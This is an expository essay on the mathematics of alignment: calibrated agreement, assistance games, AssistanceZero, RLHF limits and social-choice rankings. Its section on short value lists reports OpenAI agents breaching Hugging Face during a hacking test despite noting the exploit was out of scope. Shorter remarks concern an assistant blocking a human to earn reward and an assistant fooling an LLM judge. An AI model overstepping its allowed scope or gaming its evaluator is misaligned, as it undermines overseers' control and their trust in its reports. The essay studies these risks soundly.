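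A forecaster is decision-calibrated if her forecasts are right on average over the days on which they led her to recommend the same action. The conversational version also separates those days by the other party's previous recommendation. With three actions, there are only nine groups of days per round. Suppose that on 100 days the assistant said "merge" and Alice replied "hold", because by her forecasts holding was worth 0.2 more. Her forecasts are right on average over those days, and utility is linear in the forecast, so holding really was worth 0.2 more on average. Each disagreement therefore adds more than ε to the average utility, whereas a disagreement about numbers reduced the error by only ε², so the bound has ε in place of ε². The bound also no longer depends on the number of outcomes d, though the number of days needed still grows with d.

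The protocol for actions assumes that the assistant knows Alice's utility function and tries in good faith to maximise it. It can resolve disagreements about what will happen, but it can't align an assistant whose goals differ from hers.

The results extend to n parties, with a bound on the number of rounds that grows linearly with n. One party acts as a hub and has to be conversation-calibrated with respect to each of the others, while the others only have to be calibrated with respect to the hub. The bound is 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, or 40,000 for ten parties, which is 4,000 turns per party for any n. If every party had to be calibrated with respect to all the others' predictions jointly, the number of conditions would grow exponentially with n.

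Aaronson's bound for N agents with a common prior grows as 1/δ. Nayebi uses a version that grows as 1/δ², so the N⁷ in his theorem may be larger than necessary.

### Agreement without pooled knowledge

Two parties can agree and still miss an answer they could have found together. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. Alice and the assistant each see one random bit, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Neither bit alone helps predict the outcome, so both say 50% and agree at once. Conversation calibration doesn't help, because 50% is perfectly calibrated.

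The remedy is a stricter requirement on each party. Within every group of days that share the same last two predictions, a party's predictions must be at least as accurate as the best rule from some class, such as linear rules, applied to that party's own information. This requirement is called no conversation swap regret. If the rules also satisfy a condition called weak learning, the final predictions are as accurate as the best rule from a class that uses both parties' information. Weak learning means that whenever some joint rule beats a constant guess, at least one party has a rule using only its own information that also beats the constant guess, if only slightly. Linear rules satisfy this condition for any data.

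The two random bits are an extreme case. Suppose a change fails exactly when it uses an old library, which the assistant can see, and runs on a certain server, which only Alice knows about. If the two conditions are independent and each holds half the time, a quarter of all changes fail, but half of those that use the old library do. Each party has a partial warning, and they can combine the warnings by talking. The hazards to worry about are those that neither party can see any sign of in their own information.

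Parties who exchange only actions can lose more. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two people answer a yes-or-no question using three random bits, each +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and her partner sees b₂. The probability that "yes" is right is 0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃. Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1, so the true probability is 0.45 and "no" is the better answer. If they exchange probabilities, Alice says 0.70, her partner works out b₁ and says 0.55, and Alice works out b₂ and says 0.45. If they exchange only answers, Alice says "yes" and her partner also says "yes". Her partner would have said "yes" for either value of b₂, so Alice learns nothing and they never correct the mistake. They settle on the worse answer in this way in a quarter of all cases.

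### Cases, outcomes and value judgments

The guarantee for the wrapper of Collina and colleagues needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days, each of which is one of a series of similar cases. This is the cube of the round count, and for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 it comes to 8 billion. In Aaronson's method the same expression was the exponent of the running time, so this is still an enormous improvement. Alice, reviewing 20 changes every working day, would take 1.6 million years to get through 8 billion, and the constant in the proof raises the number to about 10^14. With ε = δ = 0.25 it drops to about 260,000 before constants. The guarantee holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes, so ordinary data may need far fewer cases. Many reviewers could also pool their cases if they were calibrated as a group.

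The guarantee covers most days, but not any particular day, however long the series is. The paper also has a result for a single conversation, with at most 3/(ε²δ) messages, or 6,000 here. But that result again assumes that both parties are Bayesians who know the correct common prior. The weaker assumptions therefore provide no guarantee for an unprecedented, high-stakes decision, which is the kind for which people would most want one.

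Both parties must also learn the outcome every time, which can be difficult. If Alice rejects a change, nobody finds out whether it would have caused an incident, so the records contain only the changes she approved, which are probably safer than the ones she rejected. For other questions, such as whether a research programme was worth funding, they may learn the answer decades too late.

Value judgments are the hardest case. If an assistant has to decide whether to tell a patient the full prognosis, no one can look up the right answer a month later. A later human judgment could serve as the outcome instead, such as the verdict of a panel that has had time to think. All the theorems apply if y is the panel's verdict, but Alice and the assistant then learn to predict the panel, including its systematic errors, much as in RLHF. The verdict also has to be independent of the conversation, because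 a panel that has already heard a persuasive answer from the assistant could confirm whatever the assistant said. A panel also can't deliver anything like 260,000 careful verdicts, let alone 8 billion.

Conversation calibration therefore seems best suited to the factual part of alignment, such as predicting whether code will fail or whether a user will later regret a purchase. It could still cover some disagreements that appear to be about values but are really about consequences.

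### How people and language models exchange estimates

The protocol also needs a calibrated human, and untrained people are badly calibrated. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They saw the right answer after each of the first 100 images. Nearly half of their ratings were at most 10% or at least 90%, yet they were on the right side of 50% only about 70% of the time. When a typical participant said 95%, the true frequency of cancer was a little over 70%, according to the paper's fitted curve.

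The participants then practised with an AI system that was 94% accurate, and afterwards rated new images without it. One group saw probabilities that were too cautious for such an accurate system, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only yes-or-no predictions. Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, where the calibration error fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041. This result fits poorly with the protocol, which calls for a calibrated model and gives the human little to learn from except outcomes. Earlier work that the paper cites found that outcome feedback alone doesn't improve calibration.

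Software could correct Alice's numbers instead. Collina and colleagues allow both sides to use the wrapper, so a program could turn her 95% into 70% before the assistant sees it. The assistant would then be agreeing with the corrected number, and Alice would still have to be willing to act on a number that isn't hers.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 Americans, recorded before and after an AI system recommended "over 21" or "under 21". On average, beliefs moved in the right direction, towards the recommendation, and people who started with higher probabilities also ended with higher ones. But beliefs moved further when the starting belief was extreme and the recommendation contradicted it. A Bayesian would move less in that case. If they considered the system 80% reliable, a recommendation of "over 21" would take them from 50% to 80%, but only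 from 5% to about 17%. A charitable reading is that people knew their extreme beliefs were overconfident, which would make a large correction reasonable.

Language models have similar trouble. Shi and colleagues gave pairs of models a six-by-six maze, with half the squares hidden from each model, and let them exchange messages for four rounds before each move. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. For three of the four, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move, and for GPT-4.1-mini it helped only slightly. The researchers then trained a small network on 100 mazes to correct each stated probability, using the previous speaker's probability as a second input. This at least doubled every model's success rate compared with uncorrected probabilities.

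The second input matters because a model may drift towards the message it has just received. Ordinary calibration can't detect this because it ignores the other party's message. When the researchers added both overconfidence and this drift to small models trained on the task, correcting for the previous message restored nearly all of the lost performance.

The gain for the large models is less impressive than it looks, because the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced every preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5. More strikingly, a short calibrated message was more useful to these models than a long explanation. Pairs that sent each other their full responses almost never solved a maze, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85%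 of the mazes when it saw the whole map.

Agreement among language models is also weak evidence that they have learned from one another. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared simulated discussions with those of real groups. It tuned the simulation on 400 human groups to match how often discussion improved a group's answer (35.8% of the time), then tested it on 100 others. The simulated groups still overstated consensus. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) includes a useful control, in which some models saw a peer's estimate before revising their own and others were only asked to reconsider. If models change their estimates just as much in both conditions, they have learned nothing from their peers, even if they end up within ε of each other.

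## Beliefs and goals with simple structure

A tolerance limits how many messages two agents need, but they still have to work out what each message implies. In Nayebi's theorems for agents with limited computing power, the exponential amount of computation comes from nested sampling, which the agents need because they can't sample directly from beliefs updated on a message. People could hardly do this in their heads, since studies that Nayebi cites put the limit of human "she thinks that I think" reasoning at four levels, or at least seven in more natural tasks. The agents don't need the nesting if the updated beliefs are easy to sample.

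### Independent features

Nayebi illustrates this with ℓ independent yes-or-no variables. Suppose these are 50 features that a code change may or may not have. There are 2^50 possible states, but 50 probabilities describe the whole prior. When the assistant learns 20 of the features, it fixes those and draws the other 30 from their original probabilities, which takes O(ℓ) steps. An agent that could sample only from the prior would have to keep drawing until a sample matched all 20 known features. If each feature has a 50% chance of being present, that takes about a million draws on average.

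Agreement can be just as easy if the objective is simple too. Suppose the safety score is a weighted sum of the 50 features, and Alice has checked half of them and the assistant the other half. Alice sends her estimate, which is the total from her own features plus the expected total from the rest. If they share a prior, the assistant can calculate that expected total and subtract it to recover hers. Alice can recover the assistant's total from its reply in the same way. They agree exactly after two messages and a few dozen additions, even though there are a quadrillion possible states.

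Nayebi doubts that real problems are as neat as this, and he leaves open which problems of interest, if any, have beliefs that are easy to sample. The beliefs have to keep their simple structure throughout the conversation, and a message can make variables dependent even if they were independent in the prior. Suppose Alice reports only that a change passed a check, and the check is a 3-SAT formula over all the features. To sample from the states that are still possible, the assistant has to find values that satisfy the formula, which is NP-hard even though the features started out independent.

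### Treewidth

Most beliefs involve some dependence between variables. A graphical model represents this dependence as a network in which each variable is a point and links join the variables that directly affect each other. Independent variables have no links. The probability of a complete state is a product of small factors, one for each point and each link, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

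Suppose 50 software modules form a chain, and a fault in one makes a fault in the next more likely. We can find the probability that the last module is faulty without summing over all 2^50 combinations, because the first module affects the rest only through the second. We sum over the first module and keep two numbers, one for each condition of the second. Then we do the same for the second module, and so on. Each link takes about four multiplications, or roughly 200 in all. If we observe a module, we fix its value in the calculation. A second pass in the other direction draws a sample of the modules' conditions.

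Treewidth measures how far a network is from allowing this. Roughly, it is the number of variables one has to track at once while working through the network in the best order. Formally, one adds links until every loop of more than three points has a shortcut across it, choosing the links so that the largest group of points all linked to each other is as small as possible. The treewidth is one less than the size of that group. A chain has treewidth 1 and a ring has treewidth 2. A hub with 49 spokes also has treewidth 1, so a single factor can affect everything else without making the treewidth large. Treewidth grows when many variables depend densely on each other.

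The standard method, the junction-tree algorithm, builds a table for each group of variables it must consider together. With n yes-or-no variables and treewidth w, the tables have up to about n × 2^(w+1) entries in total. For 50 variables, that is 200 entries at treewidth 1, about 100,000 at treewidth 10 and about 100 billion at treewidth 30. The computation required grows linearly with the number of variables but exponentially with the treewidth.

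A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential part altogether. Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, proved that when the treewidth is large, no other property of a network's shape can guarantee fast inference for algorithms that must handle any choice of factors. Their proof assumes a somewhat stronger version of P ≠ NP, along with a hypothesis about networks that Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved. The main result doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the paper uses only for sharper bounds. The result also doesn't rule out fast inference on networks with large treewidth when the factors happen to have convenient values.

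No one knows whether human beliefs and values have small treewidth. One reason for doubt is that when links are placed at random, a network's treewidth almost always grows in proportion to its size above a certain density, according to *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012). However, *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014) cites evidence that limiting treewidth reduces accuracy only slightly on real datasets, and may even improve predictions on new data. But finding the best network within the limit is NP-hard when the limit is above 1. Treewidth is even harder to assess for language models, because they don't store their beliefs as a network that anyone could inspect.

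### Starting from similar beliefs

Nayebi suggests that the prior distance between people and models trained largely on human text may be small or even negligible on average. This is plausible, since a model that has read millions of code reviews should have roughly the same idea as Alice of how often changes fail. But he offers no measurement, and a small average distance still allows large distances in some cases.

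The closest recent evidence is *SimBench* (2025), which tested how well 45 language models predict the spread of people's answers across 20 datasets. A model that treats all answers as equally likely scores 0, and a perfect match scores 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Newer models may well do better. The benchmark measures whether a model can predict people's answers, not whether it shares their beliefs. For example, a model could predict flat-earthers' answers perfectly without believing the earth is flat. The benchmark is more relevant to another of Nayebi's assumptions, that each agent can sample from the other's beliefs. These results suggest that the models of early 2025 could do that only crudely.

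Two agents with a small prior distance can still disagree strongly about rare cases. Suppose Alice and the assistant agree that 1% of code changes touch the payment system and that all the others are safe. Alice thinks the payment changes are all safe too, and the assistant thinks none of them are. Their prior distance is 0.02, and before they look at a change, their expected safety scores are 1.00 and 0.99. Once they both see that a change touches the payment system, the scores become 1 and 0. Training on human text probably brings a model closest to people in ordinary situations, because those appear in the text most often, but alignment matters most in unusual situations.

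The bound in Proposition 3 gets worse as the state space grows, because it contains the product Dν. With 50 relevant features, ν would have to be below about 10^(−15) for this product to fall below 1.

An exact common prior isn't enough to make agreement feasible, because the agents still have to interpret each other's messages. Nayebi calculated an amount of computation with 19 trillion digits for two agents who already had a common prior. Interpreting messages can be hard even with a very simple prior, as the 3-SAT example shows. Easy updating isn't enough by itself either, since it wouldn't have resolved the difference between Alice's and the assistant's priors about the contractor's code.

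If two agents share a prior and can update on each message in polynomial time, the whole conversation takes polynomial time, because the number of messages doesn't depend on the number of states.

### Noise that makes messages easier to imitate

When exact updating takes too much computation, the agents have to estimate, and adding a little noise to their messages helps. Suppose Alice must say "high" if her expected value is above 0.7 and "low" otherwise, and the true value is 0.7000001. An agent estimating that value from samples would need an enormous number of them to choose the right word. Aaronson avoids this by having even ideal agents add a little random noise to their numbers, so that a small error in an estimate makes only a small difference to the probability of each message. The noise only doubles his upper bound on the number of messages, from 1/(δε²) to 2/(δε²).

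The noise has to be shaped so that a small sampling error in the assistant's estimate has little effect. Aaronson and Nayebi use triangular noise, which is most likely to be near zero and becomes steadily less likely towards a maximum of α, between ε/50 and ε/40. For ε = 0.1, α can be 0.0025. Suppose Alice sends 0.7000 and the assistant is considering a situation in which it estimates that her expected value would have been 0.7024. With triangular noise, that situation gets 4% of the maximum weight. If a sampling error had made the estimate 0.7026, the weight would have fallen only from 4% to zero. With uniform noise, all amounts of noise up to 0.0025 are equally likely and anything larger is impossible, so the same sampling error would take the situation from full weight to zero.

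This is why the convergence proof requires noise whose probability density has a bounded derivative, so the curve has no sudden jumps. Gaussian noise, the bell curve, also qualifies. Uniform noise doesn't, because its density drops abruptly to zero at the edges. Aaronson says only that uniform noise would not work "so far as we could tell", and nobody has proved that agents using it would fail to agree.

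Nayebi treats the noise as a very simple model of obscured intentions, but it seems to be a better model of imprecise ratings. An AI system trying to mislead Alice would have no reason to send numbers centred on its true estimate.

### Assistance games

So far the agents have only exchanged estimates, but an assistant can also learn what someone wants by working alongside them. An assistance game is a game for two players, a human and an assistant, who share a reward that depends on a goal θ. Only the human knows θ. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The players try to maximise

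J = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ],

where s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the human and the assistant, R is their shared reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In Nayebi's terms there are one objective and two agents. There is also a hidden common prior, because both players know the distribution from which the game draws θ.

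RLHF rewards an answer that a rater likes, even if the rater has been fooled. In an assistance game the reward depends on the true goal, so fooling the human gains nothing. The assistant also has a reason to ask questions. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice wants to fix a bug and a 50% chance that she wants to make the code faster. She opens the test file, which she would do 60% of the time for a bug and 20% of the time for speed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bug rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the right help is worth 1, the wrong help costs 1 and a question costs 0.1, then acting now is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, while asking first is worth 0.9. The assistant should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. (The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to shutdown.)

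Planning for two players who see different things is, in general, complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P = NP. Assistance games are easier because only the goal is hidden, and only from the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who knows only what both players know and gives the human a rule in advance that assigns an action to each possible goal. The coordinator's problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent acts without seeing the full state and keeps a probability for each possibility. But with ten goals and ten actions, there are 10^10 possible rules for a single step.

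Shah and colleagues (2020) gave a simpler reduction. If we fix how the human behaves, the human becomes part of the environment, and only the assistant has to plan. After each human action a in state s, the assistant multiplies its probability for every goal θ by the chance that a human with that goal would have done a, as in the bug example. This avoids choosing rules for the human, but the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave and can't count on them to adapt to it. Solving the POMDP is still hard. The problem is PSPACE-complete with a limited number of steps and undecidable with no limit.

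### Building houses with an unknown plan

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the human sees the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The plans come from a collection of houses that people had designed, and the researchers kept some back for testing.

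The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The basic version learned to build almost nothing, probably because most early placements were wrong and lost points. The best variant built 7% of the house, partly because they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the human from working so that it could do the work itself.

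AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned superhuman chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and outputs a choice of action, an estimate of future reward, and predictions of the human's next action and the plan. During training, a search procedure uses these outputs to try out sequences of moves before choosing one, and the network learns from the results.

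The program can't store a probability for each of 10^400 plans, so it predicts each location separately, which takes 11,000 numbers. As with the 50 independent features, this simplification works because the reward is a sum. Here the sum is over blocks, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities for that location. The blocks of a real house aren't independent. The network accounts for this by predicting again after every move, so when the human lays one corner of a wall, the network can raise the probability of a wall all along that side.

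The researchers tested the assistants with two simulated humans, one trained to imitate recorded players and one that also planned ahead. In this table, an action means placing or removing a block.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
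| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Predicts the human's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation and planning | Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two imitation-based assistants correspond to a code-completion tool and to the first stage of RLHF. Switching off AssistanceZero's search after training made no difference to its results, so the network had learned to choose good actions without searching. A version without memory was no help at all.

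Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions in varying order: alone, with the expert-imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the expert-imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

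None of this contradicts the hardness results, which show that there are some POMDPs no fast algorithm can solve. Helping people build ordinary houses evidently isn't one of them, at least if the help only has to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues don't prove that their assistant is close to the best possible, and the human helper's higher rating suggests that it isn't.

The figure of 10^400 also overstates the problem's difficulty. About 1,330 yes-or-no answers would identify any one of 10^400 plans, and far fewer would usually be enough because houses are predictable. If every block were an independent random choice, the updating would be trivial, but watching the human would be useless because the blocks already placed would give no information about the rest. The assistant can help because walls, floors and roofs follow patterns that it learned from similar houses.

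Human goals are rarely this clear. Each player had a complete plan that never changed, and the researchers could score every block against it during training. An assistant helping Alice design a fair hiring process would have no such plan to learn from. The comparison also lacks a full RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF normally trains a single agent, and that raters would struggle to judge a single move, such as a step to the left, in isolation.

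The model of human behaviour may be the weakest part of the method. It came from 18 recorded sessions with five people, which was enough for this game. But assistants trained with perfectly or nearly rational simulated humans did worst when paired with other human models. To apply the method to chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that one language model play a user with a hidden task while another judges whether the assistant has completed it. The *SimBench* scores are a reason for caution about the simulated user. The judge is also a risk, because the assistant could benefit from fooling it even when there is nothing to gain from fooling the user.

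## Fewer values and simpler preferences

The house-building assistant had to learn one person's plan, but most assistants serve many people with many values. The work needed to reach agreement rises at least in proportion to the number of values. Developers can choose a shorter list of values. They can also look for structure in people's preferences that makes many opinions easy to combine.

### A short list for each use

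Nayebi leaves open which short lists of values would be enough for safety. The easiest way to shorten the list is to narrow the job. Five values might be enough for Alice's coding assistant: carry out the request, leave other code working, keep passwords out of the code, ask before doing anything irreversible, and report failures honestly. It doesn't need values about unrelated questions such as euthanasia. Even Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, such as keeping an agent to a set of approved actions.

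The list of values can stay short only if the assistant's job is narrow. If Alice asks the same assistant for a program that sorts job applications, fairness to the applicants also matters. The developer then has to block such requests or keep a longer list for them.

With a short list of values, it also takes little communication to agree on what an assistant should do, but agreement doesn't ensure that the assistant will do it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Großmann quotes one agent's remark that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". The agent continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. More communication about values would hardly have helped, since the agent had already identified the exploit as out of scope.

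### The RLHF trilemma

For general-purpose systems, the alternative is a core list that nearly everyone accepts. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend this as one way out of what they call the alignment trilemma. They argue that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse human values, computationally tractable, and robust to manipulation and changing conditions all at once. In their view, today's developers sacrifice representativeness. They collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons from raters with similar backgrounds, when true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million. The paper proposes relaxing one of the three requirements on purpose:

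| Requirement relaxed | Example | Effect on the cost of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | About 30 core values, such as human rights, in place of about a million value dimensions | M goes down |
| Robustness | 100 realistic scenarios in place of 2^100 possible contexts | D goes down |
| Tractability | A single high-stakes system trained on a billion samples | None, and the developer pays the full cost |

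Cutting the number of values from a million to 30 would divide Nayebi's minimum by about 33,000. The 30 may come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has 30 articles. Sahoo and colleagues give no source for the million.

Their case for the trilemma is weaker than their case for the remedies. They call a policy π (a way of behaving) ε-representative if

| E_h[V_h(π)] − V̂(π) | ≤ ε,

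where V_h(π) is the value that person h places on the policy, E_h is the average over the whole population, and V̂(π) is the estimate from the reward model. This is a condition on the estimate, and it doesn't require the policy to be any good. A policy that everyone hates is perfectly representative as long as the reward model predicts the hatred. The average also hides minorities. If 90% of people give a policy the top score and 10% find it intolerable, an estimate of 0.9 satisfies the condition exactly.

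Averages are cheap to estimate. If people score one fixed policy from 0 to 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

random people are enough to get within ε of the true average with 95% confidence. For ε = 0.01, that is about 18,400 people, whether the population is a large city or the whole world. Opinion polls work for the same reason. With 10,000 random people, ε would be 0.014, so developers may already have nearly enough ratings. But their raters aren't a random sample of humanity, and more ratings from the same pool won't fix that.

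Training has to choose among many policies, so the estimates must be accurate for all of them. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. For a million policies, it would be about 87,500 people, though each person would have to judge every policy.

Sahoo and colleagues give the figure of 10 million to 100 million in their abstract but never derive it. The body of the paper has a different formula, also without a derivation, in which the number of samples is at least proportional to the number of people times the number of possible perturbations, divided by ε². For 8 billion people and a single perturbation, that is 8 × 10^13, or about 4 billion times what Hoeffding's inequality requires. A stricter definition could justify the abstract's figure. If the estimate had to be accurate separately for three age groups in each of 180 countries, developers would need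 540 samples of 18,400 people, or about 10 million people in total. That seems a better aim than an accurate global average, but it isn't the paper's definition.

The robustness condition has a similar problem. It requires the policy to stay acceptable under a randomly drawn perturbation with probability at least 1 − δ, which random testing can check. If a policy passes 3,000 random tests in a row, we can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000. Checking is much harder when an adversary searches for the worst perturbation, a case the paper discusses but leaves out of its definition. According to the abstract, the paper proves that achieving representativeness and robustness together takes a number of operations exponential in the complexity of the context, but the paper states the trilemma only informally, without a proof. The trade-offs are real enough for developers to plan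 around, but the trilemma can't be used as an impossibility theorem. The argument for a short list of values is safer if it relies on Nayebi's bounds.

### Combining rankings

Even 30 values that everyone accepts will conflict. For example, an assistant that helps a user write about a neighbour has to weigh free expression against privacy, and both are human rights. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each principle as a voter that ranks possible responses. Combining these rankings is then the same problem as combining people's preferences, which social choice theory studies.

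Suppose a user asks the coding assistant for a working exploit to test a server that they say is their own. The assistant could write the exploit, explain the weakness without giving any code, or refuse. Three people rank these options:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Write | Explain | Refuse |
| Bob | Explain | Refuse | Write |
| Carol | Refuse | Write | Explain |

Carol thinks an explanation gives attackers a start without helping honest users enough. Alice and Carol prefer writing to explaining, Alice and Bob prefer explaining to refusing, and Bob and Carol prefer refusing to writing. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences go in a circle, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Whatever the assistant does, two of the three people would prefer something else.

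The Kemeny rule resolves cycles by choosing the ranking that matches the voters' judgments on as many pairs as possible. Here three voters each judge three pairs, making nine judgments. "Write, explain, refuse" matches five of them, as do "explain, refuse, write" and "refuse, write, explain". The other three rankings match four. The rule therefore produces a three-way tie, which seems fair because the disagreement is symmetrical.

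Three options have only six possible rankings, but 20 options have about 2.4 × 10^18. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) explains that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general. Finding one means choosing which majorities to overrule so that no cycle remains, while keeping the sum of their vote margins as small as possible.

### Preferences along a single line

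The cycle depends on Carol's unusual ranking. The three options lie on a line from most to least helpful, and she ranks the middle one, explaining, last. Preferences are single-peaked if the options fit on one line and everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. If Carol ranked explaining second, two of the three people would prefer it to writing and two would prefer it to refusing. The majority's ranking would then be "explain, refuse, write", with no cycle.

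This works in general. For any three options a, b and c, with b in the middle, nobody ranks b last, so anyone who prefers a to b must rank c last. If a majority prefers a to b, the same people therefore prefer a to c, and majority preferences can't cycle from a to b to c and back to a. The same argument rules out a cycle in the opposite direction. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, and any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, so there are no cycles of any length.

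Without cycles, the Kemeny ranking is the majority's ranking. For 20 options, a computer can find it in well under a second by counting the votes for 190 pairs and sorting the options. This works even if the order of the options on the line is unknown. The median voter's favourite beats every other option, and under a rule that picks it, nobody can gain by exaggerating their preferences. If Alice already wants more help than the median voter, claiming to want even more doesn't move the median.

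Single-peakedness is a demanding condition. Once ten options have a fixed order on the line, only 512 of the 3.6 million possible rankings are single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues report that finding a Kemeny ranking becomes NP-hard again under seemingly mild generalisations, where the options lie on a circle or where people prefer whatever is closest to them in a space of two or more dimensions. Two dimensions are realistic for an assistant, since its answers can differ in both caution and politeness.

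If the options form a branching tree instead of a line, computing a full ranking is NP-hard, but finding a winner is still easy. A winner may be enough when an assistant has to choose one response, but not for training a reward model, which has to score bad answers as well as the best one.

### Nearly single-peaked preferences and approximation

Real preferences are rarely single-peaked, but Elkind and colleagues say that they are often close to it. The Chamberlin–Courant rule elects a representative committee, and efficient algorithms can find that committee when deleting a few options or voters would make the preferences single-peaked. Finding it becomes NP-hard again if preferences may have up to three peaks.

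For Kemeny rankings, a few people like Carol do little harm unless opinion is almost evenly split. Suppose 1,001 people rank some answers and 50 of them don't fit the line. The 50 can't change any comparison that the other 951 decide by more than 50 votes. If all comparisons are that clear, the majority's ranking has no cycles and is still the Kemeny ranking. If some are closer, cycles can appear, but wherever the 951's ranking differs from the overall majority on a pair, that majority wins by fewer than 50 votes.

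Approximation helps when there is no such structure. The simplest method is to adopt the ranking of whichever voter disagrees least with the others, which produces at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which finds a ranking within any fixed margin of the minimum, such as 1%, though its running time grows very quickly as the margin shrinks. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) breaks cycles with a cruder method, which orders the options by how many votes they lose in pairwise comparisons and produces at most five times the minimum number of disagreements.

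A guarantee of being within a factor of five of the best ranking means little when people are evenly divided. In the exploit example, the best rankings disagree with four of the nine judgments and the worst with five, so every ranking is within a factor of 1.25 of the best. The guarantee is useful when the best ranking leaves few people unhappy, but then the choice is usually obvious. The difficulty of computing Kemeny rankings therefore seems a minor obstacle to alignment, much smaller than deciding how to treat people who disagree.

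### What RLHF does with disagreement

RLHF already combines raters' preferences, although its designers meant it to estimate a single shared preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the implications. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. If all alternatives are equally likely to be drawn, this ranking is the same as ordering responses by votes lost, so idealised RLHF is already within a factor of five of the Kemeny optimum.

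The Borda score favours compromise answers that few people dislike, but adding a near-duplicate answer can change which one wins. Suppose three of five raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Now add a paraphrase of B that all five find slightly clumsier. A gets three votes against each version of B, or six out of ten, while B gets two against A and five against its own paraphrase, or seven out of ten. B now gets the higher reward, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many similar alternatives, but someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

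Real reward models can't score every response independently, so they can misrank answers even when they learn from a single, consistent rater. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's detail and its honesty, and the rater cares mostly about honesty. The data contain two comparisons between answers that differ greatly in detail, and one in which the better answer is slightly more honest and slightly less detailed. If the total size of the weights is limited, training puts nearly all the weight on detail because that reduces the error most, and the model gets the third comparison wrong. Hollender and Kraiczy use an example like this to explain why a reward model can prefer an answer that every rater considers worse. With several raters, this can happen without an explicit limit because their disagreements keep the weights small.

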